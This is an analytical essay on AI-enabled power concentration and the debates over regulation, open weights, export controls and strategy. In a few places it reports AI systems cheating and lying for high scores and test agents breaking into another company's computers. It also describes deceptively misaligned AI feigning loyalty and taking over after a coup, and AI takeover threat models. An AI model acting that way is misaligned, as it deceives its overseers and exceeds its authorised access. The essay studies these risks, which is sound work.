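*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve human wants reasonably well, but that nothing about them guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, through votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which the paper considers the more important influence, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about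 70% of GDP. Shops stock what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money because employers need them.

Competition then pushes firms towards AI. A firm that insists on human judgement will lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and investors will favour the faster firm. Employers of human workers must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while few equivalent rules apply to AI. As people come to expect that machines will take over an occupation, fewer train for it, and the shortage of trained people makes the machines more necessary.

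A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would be much weaker if its revenue came from the profits of AI companies instead. Voters might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that gain from automation would spend their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it.

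Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but gradually lose influence. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People would collectively be twice as rich, and official statistics would show a boom, but four-fifths of all spending would serve other purposes. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

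Kulveit and colleagues argue that power could pass to AI systems themselves rather than to a small group of people. An audit for hidden loyalties would therefore help little. They say that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough either, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

One weak point is the inference that a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour will stop serving them. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a society whose army, civil service and tax base still consist of working people, so their good treatment reveals little about a society in which hardly anyone works. That reply is fair, but it means that history can neither confirm nor refute the claim. *Why do we need social singularity?*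 (2026) also objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. Unrest, a war or a financial crash might slow that progress.

In a related argument inside the industry, critics accuse AI companies of "handoverism", or planning to let AI systems take charge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most company leaders know how unwelcome this is but have no better plan. Dario Amodei, for one, calls it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will to AI.

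### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter by an author who writes as nonplus (2026), gives the most explicit numbers. It puts the chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably carry out their controllers' intentions.

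Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. This share is smaller mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

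These figures are one person's judgements, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise probabilities of catastrophe in general and asks for scrutiny of the pathways and assumptions behind them. nonplus partly meets that demand by listing separate routes and what stands in the way of each. The relative likelihood of the routes is probably more informative than the total, because it rests on the disputable claim that governments can restrain companies more easily than anyone can restrain governments.

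The 23% is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if both conditions hold. Anyone unsure of them has to multiply:

Chance = 0.23 × (chance of superintelligence this century) × (chance that alignment is solved, if superintelligence arrives)

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Fewer than 25 people in control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
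| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% |

The inputs are illustrative, but people close to the subject hold similar views. In an ECPS interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very rapid AI progress, at perhaps 50% within five years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, until this year head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That is not quite the chance that alignment fails, and he hopes for a more careful approach, but his estimate makes 50% a reasonable number to try.

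The products in the table leave out futures in which one of the conditions fails. A few people might gain control with weaker AI, or hold power for a while with AI that is not fully aligned, so the total could be somewhat higher.

If the chance of superintelligence is 80%, the formula also implies that raising the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 90% raises the chance of rule by a tiny group from about 9% to about 17%, because AI that obeys its controllers is useful to would-be dictators. This is a poor argument against alignment research, because better alignment lowers the combined danger from people and machines whenever a superintelligence would have more than a 23% chance of taking over if nobody had solved alignment. Someone who shared Christiano's worries would put that chance well above 23%. Still, solving alignment would not remove the danger from people, which is why Forethought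 and others want safeguards as well.

If heads of government are the larger part of the problem, transferring control of AI from companies to a government could make it worse. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company, and that he preferred some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which reports these remarks, replies that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, a question that Amodei and his competitors have answered for everyone else. The objection is serious, but it doesn't count against joint oversight, which could include the power to decide against building such AI.

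### Whether concentration would be a catastrophe

Even if 23% were exactly right, it would not be the chance of disaster, because twenty-five people could govern well. They might be less likely than a divided world to start a war or rush out dangerous technology. The counterarguments in the 80,000 Hours profile include that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI and that the future might still be all right. *The value of moral diversity* acknowledges that diverse values among the powerful have drawbacks as well as benefits.

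The usual reply is that unchecked power has often led to tyranny and atrocities. Hadshar adds that rulers with advanced AI could entrench themselves, making the harm last. A less dramatic reply is that people in power make mistakes, and checks let others correct those mistakes. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that a mixture of values probably improves reflection and makes possible "moral trade", in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. A small group with similar views would miss much of this benefit even if its members meant well.

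These replies justify safeguards, because relying on the kindness of whoever gained power would be reckless. They do not show that concentration would be an existential catastrophe, since that depends on who the rulers were and what they wanted, which the 23% figure does not measure. But if people have a right to govern themselves, losing it permanently would be a grave harm even under a benevolent ruler.

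### Whether AI could replace people and stay obedient

The argument assumes AI that is capable enough to replace people, and forecasts of when that might happen vary widely. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. Hadshar also lists developments that could keep power dispersed, such as strong competition that gives the public ever better models, or an intelligence explosion that stalls and lets others catch up.

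Reliability may be a harder problem than ability, and a general would be rash to replace his troops with unreliable AI systems. Christiano says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

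Supporters can answer that the human check would weaken well before it disappeared. If AI took over half the jobs in a ministry, half as many officials would be left to object to an illegal order, and the leader would have some say in who stayed. Competition between states could also push armies to adopt systems before they are reliable, as the Forethought researchers fear. And safeguards take years to agree on, so waiting until AI can replace people would leave too little time. This last answer is the most persuasive, since it requires only that such AI be plausible within a decade or two. A capable and loyal AI system would appeal strongly to a ruler because it would end the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

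The same unreliability endangers anyone who tries to seize power with AI. The Forethought researchers warn that a coup might succeed for a time, but that the AI systems behind it might then take power themselves if they were deceptively misaligned, meaning that they had feigned loyalty while pursuing their own goals. This danger might deter a sensible usurper who recognized it, but deceptive misalignment is by definition hard to detect. Even leaders who recognized the danger might still take the risk if they believed that a rival was about to act.

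Whether people or AI systems take over may hardly matter to everyone else. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some colleagues find the line between the two blurry, since most scenarios would involve both, and that some think most of the future's value would be lost either way. An audit that looks for concealed goals in a model should help against both a goal planted by an executive and one that arose by accident in training, so people who disagree about which is more likely can support the same audit.

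### Whether safeguards would survive a determined leader

Those who threaten democracy from within usually hold office already, and may be able to abolish the safeguards that constrain them. President Trump's revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI safety is a mild example. Hadshar concedes that power-seeking leaders might remove inconvenient safeguards, and the Forethought researchers call this "a real risk".

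They offer several replies. A single person cannot remove some safeguards, such as terms of service that the software itself enforces. Others become harder to remove once they work well and people understand why they exist. Many leaders may never consider seizing power unless a clear opportunity arises, so a safeguard that removes the opportunity could work without ever being directly challenged. Powerful people who do not know which of them will prevail all have reason to want protection from the others.

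The last reply is the most promising, but it weakens with time, because a rule that every party supports while the outcome is uncertain becomes a nuisance to whoever takes the lead. The reply about terms of service works better against an ordinary official than against a president, who could put legal pressure on the company or switch to one with looser terms. Buying from several suppliers is probably a stronger safeguard, since a leader would have to win over or replace all of them, and the attempt would be hard to hide. Safeguards are still useful, but these weaknesses favour the ones that need many people's agreement to undo over those that depend on the goodwill of one office.

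Domestic safeguards also cannot restrain the ruler of another country. The Forethought researchers wrote their recommendations for democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more broadly. Yet one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Other countries could seek an agreement with its ruler that included verification, or try to stay ahead. Verification depends on the openness that autocratic rulers are least inclined to allow, and staying ahead could bring about the concentrated power that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

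## The view that safety rules can themselves concentrate power

If building advanced AI requires a licence, whoever grants the licence decides who may compete. Critics of AI regulation have pressed this point since 2023, when several governments began to consider rules for the most capable models. These critics mostly agree that concentrated power is dangerous, but they argue that many safeguards would shift power towards a few companies or a government, which may be what everyone else needs protection from.

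Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, drew on the history of technology to argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Six weeks later Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, applied the idea to regulation. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responded to a white paper that proposed enforceable standards for developing frontier models and discussed licensing. He pointed out that many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, raises a similar concern, warning that a handful of companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier and which parts of the technology the public can see.

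### Licensing and the cost of compliance

Licensing gives existing companies power over newcomers, and gives the licensing body power over both. Newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the best ones already on sale, while the companies selling those models kept earning from them. Howard expected these companies to gain control of the licensing board. He thought such a board might become the most powerful group in the world.

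Licensing AI companies would also give governments more power. After the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the government had far more leverage over private companies than people had realised. For example, it controls permits for the power plants that new data centres need. If AI companies needed a licence, the government could also withhold that from a company that refused an improper request. Licensing would probably not restrain the army. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that safety laws by default exempt both militaries and the companies that work closely with them.

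Rules can favour large firms even if nobody captures the regulator, because some costs are the same for every firm. Suppose each developer must pay $5 million a year for an outside audit. The table shows what three invented developers would pay as a share of revenue under different rules.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Everyone pays for its own audit | Firms under $100 million are exempt | All share the cost by revenue |
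|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | 25% | 0% | 0.07% |
| Growing | $120 million | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.07% |
| Large | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% | 0.07% |

Without an exemption, the small developer's burden is a thousand times the large one's. A size threshold solves that problem but creates a jump in cost at the threshold. A firm with $99 million in revenue pays nothing, but at $101 million it owes about 5% of its revenue, so it has a reason to stay small or sell itself to a bigger competitor. The levy in the last column removes that jump. The three audits cost $15 million together and the firms earn $20.14 billion together, so a levy of about 0.07% of revenue covers the bill. The small developer then pays roughly $15,000 and still gets audited. But one company supplies 99% of the money, and it may lobby to cut the levy.

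Thresholds also become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, because its thresholds exempted all but the most powerful models. He later decided that the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and in newer models such as OpenAI's o1, costs were shifting from training the model to running it.

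If the cost of reaching a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a $100 million model would cost about $11 million after two years and under $4 million after three. A legislature would then have to either lower the threshold far enough to cover small firms, or leave it alone and miss models as capable as the ones it had meant to regulate.

### Restricted release and the case of Mythos and Astra

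In a restricted release, a developer keeps the full version of a model and lets others use it only through a limited service, or only if they are on an approved list. This gives the developer power over its customers, competitors and regulators, who depend on it for information. People with the full model can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to help build the next one. Howard predicted that people without full access would try to steal the model, bribe someone who had it, or take over the organisations that controlled it.

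Two releases in 2026 tested the idea. In the spring, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws largely on its own, was too dangerous to release to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. In September, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, as its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* explains. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

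Both decisions probably reduced misuse. Criminals could not simply subscribe to the strongest hacking tool available, and defenders got a head start. People who were not on the list also benefited, because when Apple repairs a flaw, every phone that installs the update gets the fix. But a hospital with old custom-built software gains little from this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that nobody defends well, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient.

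The capability stayed with the developers and the partners they chose. A foreign government that wanted to test its own networks with Mythos needed an American company to agree. No elected body had set the criteria for choosing partners. Such a list of partners is also a mild form of the exclusive access that worries the Forethought researchers in their report on AI-enabled coups.

Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely. If so, the developer has exclusive control of any one capability only briefly, which weakens the charge that restrictions concentrate power. But a company that is always six months ahead has a permanent advantage, even if competitors soon match each of its models.

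Restricting outsiders also does not prevent accidents inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. The incident supports Buterin's warning that the centre is often the source of the risk, but it counts against Howard's 2023 claim that developing a model cannot do harm because only using it can. He could reply that a test is a kind of use, but rules on use would then have to apply inside the laboratory before release, which is the sort of regulation he wanted to avoid.

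Restricted release seems defensible as a temporary measure for cyber tools. It would be easier to defend if developers published an end date and their criteria for who gets access, and if someone outside the company could add a hospital or a foreign government to the access list.

### Limits on open-weight models

A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would give the owners of closed models power over everyone who would otherwise run a model themselves, such as universities, start-ups and public services with confidential records. It would also leave more people relying on the same few systems. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could infect a large share of them. If thousands of products depended on one AI model, an attacker who found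 a flaw in it could exploit them all.

Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper objection concerns enforcement. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be tracked, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck and its methods are widely known. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

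Proponents of this view point to encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison has limits, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

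Releasing AI models openly can also lead to concentrated power. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes two fictional scenarios. In "Big AI", a wave of deepfakes pushes the United States to restrict open models, investors demand closed ones, and a few firms consolidate control. In "Decentralised mayhem", a company publishes the weights of a highly capable agent with protections against malicious changes, but a research collective breaks those protections within months. Uncensored copies spread, and automated ransomware attacks cripple shops and town governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from closed-source companies. The second scenario ends with much the same dependence on closed-source companies as the first.

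### A single AI project

Some proposals would merge the leading AI efforts into one project, run by one or more governments, to stop developers from racing one another and to leave fewer models for thieves to steal. The project's governing board would gain power over everyone outside it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme case of this, in which the board of an AI project could become an unelected world government. By default, the board would decide whose instructions the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) follows. If an intelligence explosion came next, the project might soon be able to disarm other states and block their AI programmes. It could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

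Forethought adds that a government could rein in a private company, but no higher authority could rein in a government's own project. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips, but that check is weaker if the project is run by a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain. Sharing control among governments therefore makes it harder for any one of them to seize the project, but also leaves those outside the coalition less able to resist it.

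If there is a single project, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies that agrees to renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed voting weight, so that nobody could gain influence by creating millions of digital citizens. These arguments concern what becomes more desirable if a world government is a real possibility, and Forethought does not claim that they settle whether anyone should build such a project.

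Forethought gives a mathematical reason, among others, for leaving other countries out. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Counting this way makes sense if the aim is a variety of moral views, since the last billion people probably add fewer new ones than the first. But if each person has a right to a say, the method is a poor one, because it treats leaving out more than seven billion people as a small loss.

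### Resilience and defensive technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that try to limit powerful AI to a few actors. Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. Measures to build it include warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better security for neglected networks and, more controversially, wide access to AI for defenders.

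The best example for supporters of this view is the history of cybersecurity. For years, software such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, has found flaws far faster than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence because defenders had better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker who gets advice from an AI still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether the advice came from a chatbot or a library.

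Buterin wants to speed up technology that protects people without putting anyone in charge of them. He calls this d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and about 60% of people follow their devices' recommendations to wear masks or stay home. With good air filtering already in place, that is enough to shrink the outbreak.

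He also asks what regulation he would support if superintelligence were only five years away. His first choice is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give owners a reason to secure it. If something stronger were necessary, he would build a way to pause AI into the hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would work on every chip or on none, so nobody could shut down only a rival's chips. The aim would be the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

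This proposal is more centralised than it looks, because any one of the three bodies could halt advanced AI everywhere by refusing to sign. But none of them could use that power to favour one company or country, which makes the proposal safer than licensing. Buterin admits the pause would be temporary, since he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

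Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models and dispersed control could make a superintelligence harder to contain, but they say that restrictions which might contain it would worsen the ordinary dangers of monopoly and abuse. They consider those dangers more pressing and recommend resilience, with readiness to change course. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to prefer the restrictions.

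### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if no defence were possible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

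Atomic bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few groups can produce. Bostrom imagines a world where physics let anyone make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because students would rediscover the method, and the ingredients would be too common to confiscate. Threats of punishment would not stop people who are willing to die. If even one person in a million would destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

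He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction.

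Changing people's motives would not help much. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a disaster with a given technology; it could be one or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten, halving the number of destructive people lowers their number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. That is 10% of a range that covers three powers of ten and 5% of one that covers six, which is consistent with Bostrom's estimate that halving their number might cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

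The remaining options are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Such a system would place nearly everyone in the power of those who ran it. Past police states needed many informers, some of whom could refuse or leak, but AI would do most of the watching in this system. Bostrom says almost nothing about these dangers because he considers them well known. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody should be confident it is false.

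The dispute between Bostrom and the decentralists therefore depends on whether defences can keep up with new threats. If they can, as they mostly have in computer security, universal surveillance would do far more harm than good, but if they cannot, openness would be fatal. Bostrom thinks that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous invention exists, so a society would have to accept it on the basis of a theory, without knowing whether such an invention was possible.

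The two sides are closer on present dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to buy a synthesis machine. This would concentrate control over one hazardous process. It would also make Kapoor and Narayanan's screening of DNA orders easier, because there would be a few suppliers to oversee instead of thousands of private machines.

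### Ball's balance of power

Dean Ball, a former White House official, leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published in August, Ball (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He writes for himself, not for OpenAI, as he also tells readers of his newsletter.

Ball argues that the founders of the United States wanted to balance power, not scatter it as widely as possible. They borrowed their language from Newton's physics, and he compares their design to a solar system, in which bodies of different sizes hold one another in place. AI policy could leave power too dispersed or too concentrated. The balance is wrong if any malicious person can easily harm millions, and also if individuals lack broad access to AI or if one company or a few control the economy. In an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, he took the use of AI in bioweapon research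 seriously and worried about AI companies worth $50 trillion.

Ball would reserve collective action for a small class of serious risks and keep it as narrow as possible. Otherwise, he would have the law favour individuals and small organisations. He thinks investigators should be able to trace an AI system that endangers bystanders or their property to a responsible person or organisation, but that people should also be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He acknowledges that these principles are in tension.

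Deciding which risks belong in the small class is the hard part, and Ball has not yet said who should do it. His employer has an interest in the answer, since it already decides who may use Astra's full cyber capabilities. A balance of power also needs several centres of roughly comparable strength. If one project pulled far ahead in an intelligence explosion, as Forethought fears, the others could no longer restrain it. Ball's approach is most useful beforehand, as a reason to keep any project from getting that far ahead.

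### Which safeguards spread power and which gather it

The four mechanisms and their alternatives can be sorted by who gains from each.

| Safeguards that spread power | Who gains | Safeguards that gather power | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access to the best models | Courts, legislatures, opposition parties | Licences to develop AI | Existing developers and the licensing body |
| Several independent suppliers | Buyers and smaller developers | Restricted release | The developer and its chosen partners |
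| Public reporting of capabilities and incidents | Voters, journalists, outside researchers | Limits on open weights | Owners of closed models |
| Liability for harm | Injured people and those who insure them | A single AI project | Its governing board |

Narayanan and Kapoor rank those who could control an AI system, from governments at the top, through model developers, application developers and the organisations that deploy AI, down to individual users. Their rough test is that a safeguard tends to concentrate power when it moves a decision up this list. The test is imperfect. Liability gives decisions to courts, which are part of government, yet it spreads power because anyone harmed can sue.

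A safeguard's details can change which side of the table it belongs on. A compulsory audit helps incumbents if every firm pays the same fee, but not if firms share the cost in proportion to revenue. Public reporting is the easiest safeguard to support, since Narayanan and Kapoor think transparency helps whether or not superintelligence is coming. A measure on the right of the table can still be justified if the danger is grave and no defence exists, but its supporters should have to show both and say when the extra power will end.

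Publishing a model's weights strengthens small American companies, but it also strengthens foreign armies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct but rejects their premise. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons, and the United States and its allies must keep control of where the technology goes.

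## The view that democracies should lead in AI before they negotiate

If democracies can't trust autocratic governments with powerful AI, or to keep agreements about it, they may do better to secure a lead before negotiating. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this position and has revised it several times since 2024. His company would profit from some of his recommendations, because restrictions on Chinese developers hold back its competitors. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

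### Why an autocratic lead would be dangerous

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A dictator who controlled them could rule without willing subordinates and threaten other states. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he compared a country that had fallen three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

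Amodei's January essay ranks China's Communist Party as the most serious threat, ahead of democracies with strong AI industries and AI companies. China has the second most capable AI industry, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI, including against the Uyghurs. Amodei adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries, because AI might undermine the systems deterrence depends on. It might also let one state take over another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment to retaliate. Even if several AI powers held one another in check, people under an autocracy would have little hope of overthrowing it.

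### From the entente to pacing

Amodei first set out his plan, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, expand quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The resulting lead, even if temporary, would give the coalition military superiority, which it would use to put pressure on other countries. It would also offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. The coalition would negotiate with its rivals last, over the terms on which they would give up the race.

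In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to protect the American lead with export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two sides were level, he said, the country would have to worry both that its rival's AI was unsafe and that the rival would use it to dominate.

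In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei developed this idea that a lead would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to be more cautious. He still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought biological weapons might be an exception, since dictators do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

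The June essay described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Countries with less in common could join later if they met the standards, and Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown him what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thought extra time had become more useful, because researchers can learn a lot about deception and loss of control from current models, whereas the 2023 models were too weak to be of much use for this.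 His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he still wants to restrict chip sales to China and prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. In November, Amodei restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as coordination with China on AI safety while the United States maintains its export controls.

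The main change in Amodei's position is when to negotiate with China. In 2024 he wanted democracies to gain a decisive advantage first, but by late 2026 he thought talks about safety could begin during the race. He also went from considering a slowdown untenable to considering it necessary in eight months. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, opposes selling advanced chips to China and thinks a complete pause is infeasible.

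### Export controls on advanced chips

The main instrument is a set of restrictions that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022 on China's access to advanced chips designed in the United States. The rules also cover equipment for making such chips, and they can apply to a factory outside the United States if it uses American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the aim as "kneecapping" Chinese AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the rules to a change in thinking among American policymakers, who first worried about misuse of advanced AI by anyone and then came to focus on China.

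Developers need large numbers of chips to train a model, to run many copies of it and to test ideas for the next one. A country with fewer chips can do less of all three. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that a leader can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its rival. Export controls hold back the rival, so in principle they allow a country to keep its lead without taking more risks at home.

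The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. China is further behind in producing its own chips. A policy paper by Anthropic argues that democracies must defend their lead in computing power, and The Decoder reports that it cites a forecast that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare different things, but together they suggest that much of China's capacity still runs on foreign chips.

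The United States has loosened its policy on some of those chips since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips to China. In June 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls and supported two bills then pending in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

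Supporters of chip sales argue that the United States wins if the world builds on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, takes a middle position in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He would restrict technology that threatens American security but keep most other trade. He warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade and leave China with less to lose from invading Taiwan.

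### Deterrence without a lasting lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a rival plan. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that any state could pull far ahead without interference, because its rivals would see a bid for dominance as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every major power could expect this, none would have much reason to try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

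Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to compete and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they disagree with the entente about where competition leads. The entente relies on a lead large enough to change what rivals will accept, and they expect rivals to prevent a lead of that size.

Deterrence of this kind is attractive for dealing with autocracies because it requires no trust, but each side must know how far the other's AI development has advanced. The attack that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent is usually hard to miss, but a bid for AI dominance could look much like ordinary commercial research. A government that misjudged its rival's work might sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. To avoid these mistakes, it would need spies to gather much the same information that a treaty inspector would.

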